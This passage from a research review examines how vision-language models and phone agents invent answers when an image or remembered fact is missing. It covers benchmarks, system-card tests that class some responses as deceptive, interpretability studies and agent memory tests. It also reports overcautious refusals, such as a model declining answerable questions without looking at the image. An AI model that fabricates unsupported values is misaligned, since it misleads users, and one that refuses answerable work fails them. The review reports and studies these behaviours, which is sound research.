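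Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two different regimes and becomes more conservative once told that the image is missing. The result shows that the notice affects the output, but not that a notice makes a model decline to answer, because this one came with an instruction to guess and the rest of the prompt still required an answer. The lost accuracy wouldn't matter much to the parcel agent, since the extra correct answers in mirage mode probably came from patterns in exam questions.

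When Anthropic's system clears a screenshot, it leaves a placeholder line that notes the removal but doesn't instruct the model to guess. The GPT-5.1 result gives some reason to expect that such a line would change the model's behavior. Testing whether the model then goes back to the message would require an experiment that allows it to do so.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

Several months before *MIRAGE*, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a much more encouraging result. OpenAI tested its models on questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, with all the images removed. It classed 9% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI's launch announcement described these failures as confident answers about images that did not exist.

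So GPT-5 failed 9% of the time in one test, while a group of models that included it failed more than 60% of the time in another. The two tests differ in several ways, and OpenAI changed its own test within months:

| | Phantom-0 | OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories | Questions about charts | Questions about charts |
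| Prompt | The question alone, then versions with added instructions | The benchmark's questions without their images | Versions with strict and lenient rules for the output |
| What counts as a failure | No mention of a missing image and no uncertainty | A response classed as deceptive | An attempt to answer |
| Result | Over 60% on average | GPT-5: 9%; o3: 87% | GPT-5.1: 34% under both rules; GPT-5.2: 54% lenient, 89% strict |

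Training is probably the biggest reason for the gap. During GPT-5's training, OpenAI removed important content from some requests, such as the image a question was about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The chart test was therefore close to what the model had practised. Phantom-0 includes a wider range of subjects, some of which that training may not have covered. Reasoning may matter too, since OpenAI's 9% is for a version that reasons before it answers, while Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT models with reasoning switched off.

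OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 that December, describes the score as measuring whether the model attempts an answer. By that measure, GPT-5.1 failed about 34% of the time, compared with the earlier figure of 9% for GPT-5. Some of the increase may come from the change in scoring, so the two figures are poor evidence that GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5.

GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8% of the time under strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time under lenient ones. OpenAI concluded that the model prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer. The strictness of the rules hardly affected GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 even under the lenient rules, so OpenAI's explanation covers only part of the problem.

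A field that accepts only six digits is somewhat like a strict output rule, though an agent can leave the field blank and open another app. Ahmed and colleagues' results also suggest that question format affects how often models decline to answer. Without images, their five models explicitly declined 0% to 13% of the questions in four sets that were entirely multiple-choice. Where nearly all the questions were open-ended, the models declined 23% of those about infographics and 49% of those about text in photographs. The subjects also differed, so format may not fully explain the gap.

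In the same data, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images, but also to 38% of the questions with images, possibly because the researchers had limited most models to 128 tokens of output. They counted empty responses separately because an empty response doesn't indicate that the image is missing. Scoring them as declining to answer would have made GPT-5.5 look far more careful than the evidence supports.

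### Models from the second half of 2026

Most of the models in these tests now have successors. As late as June 2026, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reported mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples, before applying its detector. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness in text conversations about health, where GPT-5.4 asked for missing context much less than GPT-5.2.

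The best evidence on newer models comes from *EarthRecord* (November 2026), which used a different test design. Agents answered questions about changes in land using satellite images, which they could look up with tools. Twelve of the questions couldn't be answered from the available evidence, and each model attempted those three times, making 36 runs in all. Ten models each declined to answer in at least 30 of these runs. GPT-6 Astra declined in all 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, while the older Gemini 3 Flash declined in only five.

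Twelve questions about satellite images are a small basis for conclusions about phones, and having insufficient evidence is different from having no image. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that the newest models behave like those in Phantom-0.

Some models now have the opposite problem and give up without viewing the image. On questions that required recognising something in an image, GPT-6 Astra declined in 38.8% of runs, and in 95% of those it had not viewed an image. Claude Opus 5.5 declined in only 4.2%. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. So GPT-6 Astra often gave up on questions that another model could answer by looking. A phone agent with the same habit would report that it no longer had the collection code when it could have reopened the message.

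### Removing the image partway through

When a screenshot is dropped from an agent's context, it can leave behind text that helps the model recover the fact it needs, or that makes the fact look available when it isn't. Phantom-0 can't show which effect is stronger because its images were never sent, so the only sign of them in the context is a question worded as if they were there. Experiments that remove an image after the model has begun using it are closer to the agent's situation.

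*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an image-removal experiment on QVQ-72B-Preview, an open model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The researchers first let the model solve visual maths problems normally and divided each chain into eight equal parts. They then went back to a chosen point, kept the text written so far, removed the image and had the model finish from the text alone. They also removed the model's stored computations from the image, so it could not use those in place of the image.

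Sun and colleagues excluded the 30.9% of problems that the model could solve from the question text. On the rest, the model scored 43.1 with the image present throughout and 40.9 when the image disappeared halfway. Removing the image early lowered the score by about 20 points. The researchers say the loss shrinks roughly exponentially, in proportion to $e^{-k}$ after $k$ of the eight parts. The formula fits only loosely. If the loss were 20 points at the start or after one part, the formula would predict a loss of one point or less by halfway, but the measured loss was 2.2 points.

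Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting. They interpret the small loss of accuracy at the midpoint as a sign that the model relies too much on its own text and too little on the image. But the model may already have the information it needs from the image, just as someone solving a geometry problem can put the diagram away after copying down the lengths and angles. The accuracy figures fit both explanations equally well.

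This is good news for the parcel agent if the text contains 481906. But a maths problem states its question at the start, so the model can work out which details to copy while the image is there, whereas the agent may not learn that it needs the code until step 12. Accuracy also doesn't show what happened in the failed runs. The model might have invented a length, made an arithmetic error or said that it could no longer see the diagram.

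*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) has an example closer to the agent's problem. A model correctly answers that the only yellow star in a picture is in the lower left. It is then asked how many green objects are there, and its earlier answer has no information about them. If the image were gone by then, the model would be in the same position as an agent whose summary records only that it "opened the message with the code".

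Other work on visual forgetting leaves the image in place and studies how much the model uses it. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that attention to the image, a measure of how strongly the model draws on it, fell to almost nothing as reasoning went on. Reinserting the image at intervals restored attention and improved the reasoning, and so did inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back". *Remember-R1* (August 2026) still treats the problem as unsolved and tries to eliminate it through training. The inserted sentence adds few tokens, but it can help only while the image is in context. An agent that has dropped its screenshot needs the screenshot again or a written record of the digits.

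### When the remaining text is wrong

Text left in the context can also mislead a model. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested this by swapping the image midway through a model's reasoning and asking the model to check its work. Accuracy fell by 20% to 55%. The new images weren't too hard, since performance on the two sets differed by only 0.1% to 6.3% when the models saw each image on its own. With their earlier reasoning in the context, the models often failed to use the new image.

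A milder version of this effect can occur in ordinary conversation. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested five open models on series of questions about images, with and without the earlier conversation in context. Including the conversation raised one measure of hallucination by 11.7 percentage points, and the models tended to repeat and extend their own earlier claims. All five models are small and fairly old, so the size of the effect may differ in current agents.

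Both results matter for an agent that reopens the courier's message. If its notes contain the miscopied code 489106, the model may type that code even though the correct one is back on the screen. Reopening the message is much safer if the agent reads the code again and replaces the old note.

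## What studies of model internals show

The experiments described so far compare what a model receives with what it outputs, so they can't show how it arrives at an invented answer. Other researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as its input passes through dozens of layers. Their studies cover the middle step, in which a model answers without support. None removes a screenshot from an agent's context during a task, and several use only text questions.

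### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. They label a set of examples for the property, record the model's activations on each, and fit a formula such as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers the probe learns without changing the model, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability $p$ that the example has the property.

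A probe that predicts a property better than chance shows that the activations contain information related to that property, but not that the model uses it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

A probe's accuracy may also come only from the wording of the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this by comparing probes with classifiers that had only the question and a few labels, such as its subject. The probe was better than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether a model would decline or give a wrong answer, by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. It was at most three points better at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, a difference within the noise.

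### Mirages in the activations

*Mirage Probes* applies the method to questions about images. The researchers asked each model every question with and without its image, then labelled the answer given with the image. They labelled it "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer. If the model answered confidently both times but differently, they set the example aside as ambiguous.

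They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. When versions of one question produced both labels, they paired one example of each, so that the image and the question's meaning were the same within each pair. They kept two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and dropped a third that gave too few non-mirage answers.

The probes covered every layer of each model's language part, including the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the input. The table compares probes on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) with a simple classifier that uses only the words of the response. Guessing would score 50%.

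| Model | Benchmark | Paired examples | Probe | Words of the response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 98 | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48 | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 18 | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 222 | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 314 | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 202 | 57.2% | 45.5% |

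The activations seem to contain some information that the words don't, mainly on VQA-RAD. But the signal is modest and depends on the pairing. In the larger, unpaired dataset, the word classifier beat the same kind of probe for both models on every benchmark.

A probe that used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image did much better, scoring between 71% and 97% on the paired data. Those scores are harder to interpret because the label also comes from comparing the model with and without the image. If the activations without the image include those from a response such as "I can't see an image", the probe can recover the label almost directly. An agent that has lost its screenshot couldn't use this probe, since it has no image to compare.

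### Why the label is only a proxy

The researchers could not tell from an answer alone whether the model had used the image, so they inferred it from whether the answer changed when the image was removed. But a model might correctly read a subscription price of 9.99 from a screenshot and also guess 9.99 without it. If the two answers are worded similarly, the rule labels the first one mirage-like even though the model read the screen.

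The rule works even less well for lost codes. If a model reads 481906 from the screenshot and invents 730155 without it, both answers are confident but they differ, so the example is labeled ambiguous and excluded. The data therefore contain almost no examples of the parcel agent's failure. *Mirage Probes* describes its labels as heuristic and its main result as correlational.

Ahmed and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before doing any training of their own, for whether the image was the right one for the question, which is closer to the agent's problem. The invalid images were blank, from the same subject area, or from a different one. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random valid example above a random invalid one, where 0.5 is guessing. The score rose from 0.66 in an early layer to 0.83 in a late one.

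The model's activations partly separate valid from invalid images, but the model still produced mirages on 45% of the invalid ones. A third of the invalid examples were blank images, which are presumably the easiest to spot. If the late-layer probe ranked all the blank images perfectly, its score on the wrong images would average only about 0.74. A phone agent at step 12 has wrong images rather than blank ones, so 0.74 may be the better estimate of how well a probe would work there.

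### False pictures or patterns in the text

*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages have two causes. In textual bias, the model ignores the image and answers from patterns in the question. In what the paper calls spurious images, the model forms a false internal picture and answers from that. *Mirage Probes* suggests that VQA-RAD mirages are mostly of the second kind, which would explain why probes work better there than on benchmarks that have both kinds.

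As evidence, the researchers measured how the question's wording changed Ovis2.5-2B's probability for the correct answer, compared with the prompt "What is the answer?" The wording raised the probability on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but lowered it on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini also judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD examples labelled mirage-like needed the image, compared with 58% and 50% for the other two benchmarks. But 99% of the non-mirage examples in VQA-RAD needed it too, so the 98% reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. VQA-RAD also has free-form and yes/no questions, while the other benchmarks are multiple-choice, which could affect the probes. Training separate probes on questions that needed the image and questions that didn't failed to improve accuracy. The researchers present the two causes as a hypothesis.

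A false internal picture is at least possible. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, calculated the average difference in activations between images with and without a given thing, such as a cat. They then added that difference to the model's activations while it answered a question about something else. At the most responsive layer, the output mentioned the added object 59% of the time on average across six models. This shows that the researchers' intervention caused the mentions, but it doesn't show that models form such pictures by themselves when an image is missing. What the researchers added may also be closer to the word "cat" than to a picture of one.

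The false-picture explanation may fit an invented collection code, since the question contains no clue to the digits. But a model can also produce six arbitrary digits without any picture, just because the field is labeled "collection code".

### Heads that copy the prompt's number

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) changed components inside the model. They took photographs whose objects a model could count correctly, then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the picture contained, such as "the four waterlilies" when there were three. The models mostly kept to the true count when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they increasingly repeated the prompt's number, in up to 80–90% of cases.

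To find which attention heads were responsible, the researchers switched them off one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the prompt's number to the true one. Then they switched off the top three together in Qwen2-VL-7B, and the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Janus-Pro-7B. As a control, they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers.

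| Model | Repeats the prompt's number: normal | Random heads off | Selected heads off | Gives the true count: normal | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary counting hardly fell, and in LLaVA-OneVision it rose by about four points. When the prompt gave the wrong colour for an object, switching off the same heads also cut the error rate from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

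Many of the attention heads were in the first layers. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision components but share an underlying language model, and half of their top ten heads were the same. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the behavior comes mainly from the language model.

This is good causal evidence that certain heads make these models favor text over images. But the image was always in context, so the study doesn't directly test what happens when it is missing. The result is more relevant to an agent that reopens the courier's message with the faulty note 489106 still in context. If the screenshot is gone, switching off such heads can't recover the code, and it might make the agent worse at copying a correct note. In the study, the models could still repeat a sentence from the prompt with the heads off, but that sentence named an object and contained no string of digits.

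Errors can come from a model's visual processing as well as from text. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested five models. Here too, the models had the image, and they were asked about objects that were absent from it but often appear in similar scenes. Weakening the components most active during errors cut false claims to have seen the object by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The components that normally carry visual information pushed towards the wrong answer whenever the model got it wrong, but the method makes that likely because it copies their activations from a run that ended in the wrong answer.

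### A default "can't answer" pathway

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, declines to answer. They built a more readable copy of the model out of features, which are units that often match a recognisable idea. They traced which features in the copy led to an answer, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the real model.

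Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model, and it declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features was active, apparently by default for any user request. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered basketball. When they activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

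The same pathway may explain an error the model made without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiarity features were weakly active, even though the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

An agent might invent a collection code in a similar way. The courier's well-known name and a summary line such as "opened the message with the code" could activate familiarity features even though the digits are no longer in context. This is a hypothesis, since Lindsey and colleagues found the pathway using text questions about remembered facts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of tracing to Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model that accepts images, so the hypothesis can be tested. Researchers could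 remove the summary line, see which features change, and check whether suppressing those features makes the model decline to give a code.

In the original experiments, activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline to answer the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong to have much effect. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

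### Answering first, doubting later

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found almost the reverse order in ten open models answering text questions. One of their three datasets removes a document that the answer depends on, which is the closest text equivalent of a dropped screenshot. They measured each model's preference just before its first word:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

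The two $z$ values are the model's scores for the most likely first word of an answer and of a refusal. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model is more likely to answer than refuse, and its sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. $\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, and its best result was 0.91 on the missing-document questions. However, it was still positive for 27% of all unanswerable questions.

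The push towards answering built up through the earlier layers. The push towards declining came mostly in the last 20% or so of layers and was often too weak. Strengthening the components that produced the push towards declining by up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

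The disagreement with Lindsey and colleagues may come from the models or the methods, since one study traced a few chosen prompts in one model and the other averaged over thousands of questions. The remedy depends on which account is right. A developer should make familiarity harder to trigger if it suppresses a default refusal, but should strengthen the refusal if it is late and weak.

Getting a model to start a refusal may not be enough to make it decline. Kazei changed Qwen3-1.7B's activations so that every response opened like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations gave the same share. The opposite activation change turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact, so in this model the tendency to decline is at least partly separate from its ability to answer correctly.

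### How the findings fit the theories

The heads that copy the prompt's number fit the idea that the language part of a model can override the image. But the same models counted correctly when asked directly, so they don't ignore images altogether, as the model in Proposition 1 does. Textual bias is closer to Proposition 1, and both apply more to predictable prices than to random codes.

Given Proposition 2, we would expect a model to form false internal pictures if it fills in a likely image. The evidence that models do fill in a likely image when one is missing is still correlational, because the causal studies either planted the content or left the real image in place.

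Ackermann and Emanuilov doubted that a model can tell when it should decline to answer. Results from Nguyen and colleagues and from Ahmed and colleagues weaken that objection, because a model's activations often differ when the evidence for an answer is missing. But this difference isn't fully reliable, and models frequently answer anyway, so developers can't assume that a model will decline when it lacks evidence.

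These studies give mixed support to the incentive account. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence about Michael Batkin with "Pickleball" when it was run without the assistant format, but declined to answer as an assistant, so training can teach a model to hold back. The invented Karpathy paper resembles the fake references that Naboulsi found more often after post-training, and misplaced familiarity might be part of the reason. But none of these studies varied the reward during training, so they can't show whether scoring made the models more willing to guess.

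## Agents observed on tasks that depend on earlier screens

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what the model could see and then asked it a question. An agent doing a task has to find the facts itself, remember them through later screens and use them. Tests on such tasks can therefore trace an error from the lost screenshot to the wrong action. Their scores are harder to interpret, because an agent can fail by inventing a value, leaving it out, running out of steps or stopping early.

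### The tasks and agents in MemGUI-Bench

In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 GUI agents 128 tasks in 26 Android apps. Guo and colleagues call *MemGUI-Bench* the broadest direct evaluation of memory in mobile agents. In 115 of the tasks, the agent must remember something from an earlier screen. The other 13 are ordinary tasks for comparison, such as creating a note with a given title and text. The tasks take a person 3 to 160 steps, 36 on average, and 100 of the tasks involve more than one app.

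In one task, the agent looks up the share prices of NVIDIA and Apple, calculates the value of 50 shares of one and 75 of the other, and reports the total. In one of the longest tasks, it opens the pages of ten apartments and writes a note listing each one's address, rent and size. The researchers chose apps that work without signing in so that they could reset the phones quickly, and no task involves a login code. Most of the facts are prices, ratings and specifications, and a model can easily produce plausible values for these. The phone numbers in two of the apartment tasks are more like the parcel code.

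Seven of the agents are frameworks, programs that organise calls to a general model, and all seven used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its extended reasoning switched off. Five of these, including M3A and Agent-S2, keep a running text summary of the task. The other four agents are smaller models trained to operate a screen directly. Among them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B keeps the last five turns of its conversation, and CogAgent keeps nothing from earlier steps. Each agent could take up to about 1.4 times as many steps as a person needed.

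### How accurate the judging is

Gemini models also judged the runs, in up to three stages. The first judge sees the task, the list of actions and the last three screenshots, and passes only clear successes. For the remaining runs, another model describes every step, and a second judge uses those descriptions and the same three screenshots to decide. If the second judge can't decide, it lists the earlier screenshots it needs, and a third judge receives them and must reach a verdict.

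Three human experts labelled 256 runs as successes or failures to check the judge's verdicts. Of the runs that the judge passed, 82.5% were real successes, and it passed 80.0% of the real successes. These percentages correspond to 52 successes that the judge passed, 13 that it missed and 11 failures that it passed by mistake, so it got 24 of the 256 runs wrong, about 9%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, since the judge counted 63 successes and the experts 65, so an agent's overall success rate is more reliable than the verdict on any single run.

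A version of the judge that cost three times as much scored 93.1 on F1, which combines those two percentages, compared with 81.2 for the version above. The researchers used the cheaper version for their main results because of the difference in cost. The experts labeled only whether runs succeeded or failed, so this check doesn't show how accurately the judge measures memory or how accurately it explains why a run failed.

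### Success rates and retention

To measure memory separately from success, Liu and colleagues calculate an information retention rate for each task:

$$\mathrm{IRR}_i = \frac{C_i}{T_i} \times 100\%$$

$T_i$ is the number of facts that task $i$ requires, and $C_i$ is the number that the agent correctly recalls and uses. A successful run automatically scores 100%. A run that fails before the agent handles any of the facts scores zero.

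The table lists four agents alongside their scores on AndroidWorld, an older test in which only 6 of 116 tasks depend on memory. The task counts in the middle columns are inferred from the published percentages.

| Agent | AndroidWorld | All 128 tasks | Ordinary tasks | Memory tasks | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | – | 32.8% | 9 of 13 | 33 of 115 | 39.3% |
| Agent-S2 | 54.3% | 27.3% | 7 of 13 | 28 of 115 | 39.5% |
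| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 6.2% | 5 of 13 | 3 of 115 | 5.7% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 49.1% | 5.5% | 5 of 13 | 2 of 115 | 2.6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in scores between AndroidWorld and MemGUI-Bench to memory, which probably explains much of it. On MemGUI-Bench, GUI-Owl-7B completed 38% of the ordinary tasks but under 3% of the memory tasks. But 38% is still far below its 66.4% on AndroidWorld, so the new apps or the step limit probably lowered its score too. Even the comparison within MemGUI-Bench doesn't isolate memory, because the memory tasks are much longer than the ordinary ones, none of which takes a person more than 25 steps.

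The average retention rates are higher than the agents' retention on failed tasks, because every success counts as 100%. M3A's 33 successes account for most of its 39.3% average. On the 82 memory tasks it failed, its retention averaged about 15%, and the same calculation gives 20% for Agent-S2.

The researchers also conclude that moving information between apps is the main bottleneck. M3A's success fell from 46.4% on tasks in one app to 30.0% on tasks in four, and Agent-S2's fell from 50% to 10%. However, all 13 ordinary tasks are in the one-app group. Without them, M3A completed 4 of 15 one-app tasks (27%) and 29% to 30% of the tasks with two, three or four apps, so its success didn't fall as the number of apps rose. Agent-S2 still did worse with more apps, falling from 7 of 15 one-app tasks to 1 of 10 four-app tasks, but ten tasks are too few to say much about four-app work.

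### What counts as memory hallucination

The 11 agents failed 1,265 first attempts in total, and 72.3% of these failures were timeouts. In one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B tried to rename a recording by deleting the old name one character at a time and ran out of steps. The researchers classified the other 343 failures and attributed 58.9% of them, on average, to three kinds of "memory hallucination". If that average holds across all 343, it amounts to about 200 runs, or 16% of all failures.

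That figure is easy to mistake for a rate of fabrication. The definitions and examples show that it covers several different errors:

| Class | Definition | Example | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial memory hallucination | The agent retains some of the facts but not all | It uses 143.92 as Apple's share price after seeing 226.91 | Probably |
| Process memory hallucination | The agent loses track of the task, and retention is zero | It finds the right chart, then declares the task finished without writing the note | No, it stopped early |
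| Output memory hallucination | The agent follows the right steps but the final output is wrong or incomplete, and retention is zero | It sees two lists of nine apps and writes down four names from one and seven from the other | No, it left names out |

The share-price run is the closest match to the parcel agent. UI-TARS-1.5-7B saw Apple's price at step 9 but used the wrong one at step 15, when the screen with the price was no longer in its five-turn window. It multiplied 143.92 by 75, added the correct value of the NVIDIA shares and reported a total of 19,290 dollars, more than 6,200 dollars below the correct total of 25,514.25.

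NVIDIA's price was also six steps old when the agent used it correctly, so the number must have still been available in text or on a later screen. The wrong Apple price ends in .92, as does NVIDIA's price of 169.92. The model may have mixed up the two prices, or the match may be a coincidence. The agent could also have misread or miscopied the Apple price while it was on the screen, so the error may not be a fabrication.

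In the example of output hallucination, M3A wrote down 11 of the 18 app names. If each name counts as a fact, the retention rate is 61%, which better fits the definition of partial hallucination. The rate is zero only if each list counts as a single fact that the agent must reproduce in full. The boundary between these two classes therefore depends on how the judge divides a task into facts.

For several agents, the most common class was process hallucination, which need not involve an invented value. It made up 86.7% of the non-timeout failures for Mobile-Agent-V2 and 72.0% for GUI-Owl-7B. Agent-S2 mostly had partial failures (the paper gives both 58.2% and 66.7%), which can also be simple omissions. An agent that invents a price and then runs out of steps counts as a timeout, so the three classes can exclude fabrications as well as include other errors.

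### Removing and extending an agent's memory

The researchers also changed the memory of four agents and reran them on 40 of the tasks. Comparing each agent before and after the change gives stronger evidence about memory than comparing different agents, because the underlying model stays the same.

| Agent and change | Success before | Success after | Retention before | Retention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
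| M3A without its summaries | 32.5% | 2.5% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Agent-S2 without any memory | 27.5% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B without its written reasoning | 7.5% | 7.5% | 4.6% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B without earlier turns or reasoning | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| M3A with the full conversation | 32.5% | 52.5% | 35.1% | 53.5% |

M3A completed 13 tasks with its summaries and one without them. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent needs some short-term memory to function, which seems right for M3A and Agent-S2. The two small models completed so few tasks to begin with that their results add little evidence.

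A retention rate of zero doesn't show what the agents did after losing the facts. An agent that types an invented price scores zero, and so can one that says it no longer has the price. An agent without summaries might also forget that it has visited the shop and keep going back until its steps run out. The difference would matter to the parcel agent's user, since only the invented price puts a false value into a form.

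An agent's retention score can fall almost to zero without any change in its behaviour. In a separate analysis, the researchers set a token limit for each task and scored retention as zero in any run that exceeded it. This rule alone lowered the score of Agent-S2, which uses about 41,760 tokens per step, from 39.5% to 0.1%.

By contrast, keeping the full conversation raised M3A's success across all 128 tasks from 32.8% to 51.6%, the best result in the study. M3A completed 24 more tasks with the same model, so lost information probably caused many of the original failures. The gain could come from old screenshots, old text or both. Even with the full conversation in context, M3A failed nearly half the tasks.

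Liu and colleagues also cite UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which keeps five turns of history and completed 3.1% of the tasks, as evidence that short histories cause failure. That comparison is much weaker because UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a far smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When agents could try each task up to three times, the success rate of Agent-S2, which saves lessons from earlier attempts, rose from 27.3% to 49.2%. The researchers credit this 21.9-point gain to its long-term memory, but T3A, which has no such memory, gained 19.5 points, so most of Agent-S2's gain may come from having more attempts. On the 40-task subset, removing the saved lessons lowered Agent-S2's success rate within three attempts from 45% to 25%, which is better evidence that the lessons help.

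### Newer tests of phone agents

All the frameworks in *MemGUI-Bench* used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so the success rates are probably out of date. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) tests newer models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, on the same tasks, but its results aren't directly comparable because it allows more steps. Its limit is 2.5 times the number of steps a person needs, plus one, so a 36-step task gets 91 steps instead of about 51 in *MemGUI-Bench*. Since most of the original failures were timeouts, the longer limit could raise scores without any improvement in memory.

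*VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) uses different tasks and includes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which planned actions for a smaller model to carry out. It attributes the failures mainly to problems with perception and memory. This suggests that memory remained a weakness in somewhat newer systems, though a perception problem can mean that the agent misread a screen that was still in context.

*MemU-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can find facts in a user's past activity. It has 118 deliberately vague tasks and 29 long records of phone use, from which the agent builds a memory before it starts. The benchmark checks the results against the apps' databases. That method could help with the problem of zero retention, because a database would show whether the agent entered a wrong value or none.

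### Planting details that nobody asked the agent to remember

In most MemGUI-Bench tasks, the instructions name the facts the agent will need. The parcel agent was not told in advance that it would need the collection code. Tang, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *DMV-Bench*, using an online furniture shop they built for the purpose.

The shop sells 1,000 products, and each product's photo includes a small object in a particular colour, such as a red baseball cap on a chair. Each product has a different combination of object and colour, which appears only in its photo. The researchers searched all 13,140 pieces of text in the shop for the objects and colours and found none.

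An agent first browses one kind of furniture for 22 to 28 steps, with instructions that tell it to compare products but don't mention the added objects. It repeats this with other kinds of furniture for a total of 5, 10 or 15 sessions, or 50 in a smaller trial. Its context is cleared between sessions, and only a separate memory store remains. Finally, the agent receives a request such as "take me back to the product with the red baseball cap". It succeeds if it adds exactly that product to the wishlist.

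The researchers recorded the browsing once for each model and replayed it to seven memory designs, so every design received the same screens. The three designs with names ending in "-lite" are the researchers' own versions of published systems. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

| Memory design | What it stores | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 5 / 15 / 50 sessions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 5 / 15 / 50 sessions |
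|---|---|---|---|
| NoMemory | Nothing | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| TextOnly | The kind of product | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Caption | A written description of the page | 58.9 / 50.5 / 47.7% | 67.9 / 62.3 / 58.1% |
| WorldMM-lite | Events, general facts and images, stored separately | 43.5 / 38.2 / 37.0% | 37.3 / 29.7 / 27.5% |
| MMA-lite | Items with reliability scores | 46.1 / 35.8 / 36.9% | 47.7 / 39.4 / 35.2% |
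| M2A-lite | A raw log and summaries | 65.7 / 61.9 / 64.7% | 69.0 / 62.6 / 59.8% |
| DualMem | The photo and a written description | 82.7 / 71.3 / 65.1% | 81.2 / 74.6 / 68.3% |

DualMem, the researchers' own design, did best throughout, although its lead over M2A-lite in the 50-session Gemini trial was under half a point and could easily be chance. When a request arrives, DualMem gives every stored product a score:

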